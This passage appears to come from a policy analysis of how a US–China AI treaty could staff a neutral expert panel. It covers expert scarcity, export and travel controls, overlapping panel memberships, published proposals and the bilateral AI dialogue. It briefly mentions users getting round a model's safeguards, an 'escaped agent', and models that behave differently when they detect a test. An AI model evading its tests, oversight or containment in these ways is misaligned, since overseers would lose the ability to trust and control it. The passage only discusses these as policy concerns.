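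These chances hold only if the experts' absences are unrelated. If three of the four once worked for the accused company, all three may have to step aside together, and the 74% would not apply. A roster should therefore draw its scarce experts from as many former employers as it can. Permanent strikes would be even worse, because two governments that removed eight people in the first dispute would need only two more strikes each to remove the last four in the second.

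### Governments can withhold access

The access rows list access separately for each expert, but one government order can shut out a whole panel. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came three days after the models' release and followed a report that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. The department cited national security. Anthropic disputed the report and switched the models off worldwide. *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards.

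If the same order arrived during a dispute about an American model, nobody on the panel could test the model, because the treaty would already have excluded Americans and the order would exclude everyone else. Such an order need not be aimed at the treaty. This one was about cybersecurity, and it would still have stopped a panel's work for weeks.

Older American rules create a similar but milder problem. Export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when it happens in the United States. The rules might cover a developer's training code, depending on how the government classifies it. A Brazilian panellist might therefore need a licence to read the decisive file from the US government, which would be a party to the dispute.

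US chip rules could interfere with re-running a disputed workload. In November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A neutral data centre with American chips might therefore need US permission before letting a Chinese company help repeat its own run there.

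China has mostly restricted the movement of people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets or be detained there by the Americans. The Information reported a few weeks later that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely. A hearing in Geneva or Singapore would avoid the need to visit the United States, but it would not help employees who cannot freely leave China. The panel could question Chinese engineers by video, though an official would probably be in the room.

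The two countries' limits therefore affect the count differently. China's apply mainly to Chinese citizens, whom the nationality rule already bars from the panel, so the panel loses advisers and witnesses rather than members. The American limits apply to foreigners, who are the only people still eligible to serve. To address both, the treaty would have to require each government to issue visas, export licences and exit permits to everyone on the roster when they join it. It would also have to set out what happens if a government withdraws one during a case. Neither government would like this, but without it a government could still block experts by denying them permission to travel, however tightly the treaty limited its right to refuse them.

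### The same people on several bodies

Planners could also overestimate the pool by adding up the members of existing bodies. The UN's 40 panel members and the EU's 60 make at most 99 people, because Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, sits on both panels. Hjalmar Wijk of the EU's panel also helped investigate OpenAI for METR. Neither arrangement is improper, and both are to be expected when several institutions look for well-known experts in a small field.

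Most members of these bodies would not ease the shortage anyway. Bengio, for example, is Canadian and has spent most of his career at a university, so he would satisfy the nationality rule and probably the employment rule, but he would not obviously count among the 3,000 people with frontier training experience. A treaty body would want the few members who do have that experience, but their time is limited. If three bodies list the same 12 people and each counts on nine being free, all three could be short of panelists in the same month.

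Overlapping membership also makes agreement between bodies weaker evidence than it appears, because one persuasive person may have sat on all of them. A treaty body could publish its members' other appointments and allow only one member of any outside panel to sit on a given case. The second rule would shrink the roster again, so it might be better applied only to panels that had already addressed the disputed question.

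### What published proposals would change

The most detailed published plan for choosing AI experts is *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), which set out the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's ideas while states were still negotiating over the panel. An early draft of the UN resolution had proposed 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 individuals elected by the General Assembly. The proposal kept a committee of 15 to 20 experts but replaced the 40 individuals with 40 governments, which would approve the Secretary-General's list of experts.

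Their committee would exclude anyone who currently works for a government or the private sector, or who earns significant money from either as a consultant. It would admit former employees, and the footnote defining these ties does not mention shares. These rules are in some ways far more lenient than those in the imagined dispute. All 450 former employees in the middle case could apply, except those who had since joined a government or another company.

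That exception could be large. Many people who leave a developer start their own companies, and the ban covers the whole private sector, not just developers. The ban on government employees would exclude the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few public bodies with hands-on knowledge of frontier models. It is also unclear whether professors at state universities count as government employees. If they do, the plan would rule out nearly every academic in China and many in the United States.

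Morse and colleagues would reserve some of the committee's places for experts in particular subjects, such as AI risk, because the list of names could otherwise meet every quota and still include no one who knew the subject. This would suit a treaty well, which could reserve its three frontier seats in the same way.

The plan's role for governments would work badly in this dispute. The council of 40 states would decide by a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, so no single country could block the list. In a treaty with two parties, a two-thirds majority requires both, so each would have a veto. The council could also amend the experts' report by the same majority. That may be tolerable for a general survey of AI, which is all the plan was designed for, but a panel's finding about what a cluster was used for in the spring should not change because 27 governments would prefer another answer. The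 plan would also let any member state add a dissenting footnote, which is a much safer way to handle disagreement.

Treaty drafters would probably also look at older arms-control agreements, but one common clause would not suit a treaty between only the United States and China. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows only citizens of its member states to serve as inspectors, which excludes hardly anyone because it has more than 190 members. Under a two-country treaty with the same clause, every eligible inspector would be American or Chinese, and a nationality rule like the one in this example would then exclude all of them. The treaty would have to open its roster to citizens of countries that had not signed, or bring in other countries as members first. The 2025 draft that would let a technical body have chips switched off makes this choice more urgent, because a government will look harder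 at the nationality of people with that much power.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments have started to talk about AI, though not about panels. The first round took place in New York in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both sides announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet again by November.

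Very little is known about who takes part below the two leaders. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident in the other for an attack.

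Staffing the channel is easier than staffing a panel because its officers represent their governments and don't need to be neutral. But they do need to understand quickly what an escaped agent is doing, so both governments will want people with frontier experience. Each person they hire becomes a state employee whom the other side would refuse on a panel.

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected talks in Shenzhen to cover shared testing methods and a direct way to send alerts. Presidents Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)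 reports that China's official account recorded calls for cooperation but no specific safety mechanism, and that Trump, at the same summit, opposed global rules that might stifle AI. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), still described the next round as set for that month. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

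American specialists at a Brookings event in October had modest hopes for the talks. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable framework, partly because the two sides lack the data they need to negotiate. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges, such as on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, or how to contain them reliably. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding to it over time.

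Even with a modest agenda, exchanges like these would help a future panel. Engineers from both countries could use invented data to draft shared estimates of a cluster's normal efficiency, which a panel would need. Each side would also learn which of the other's experts argue in good faith, which declarations of interests don't show. But the exchanges would have to include people who have trained frontier models, most of whom still work for developers. China would have to let its engineers travel, and the United States would have to decide what its own engineers may tell their Chinese counterparts.
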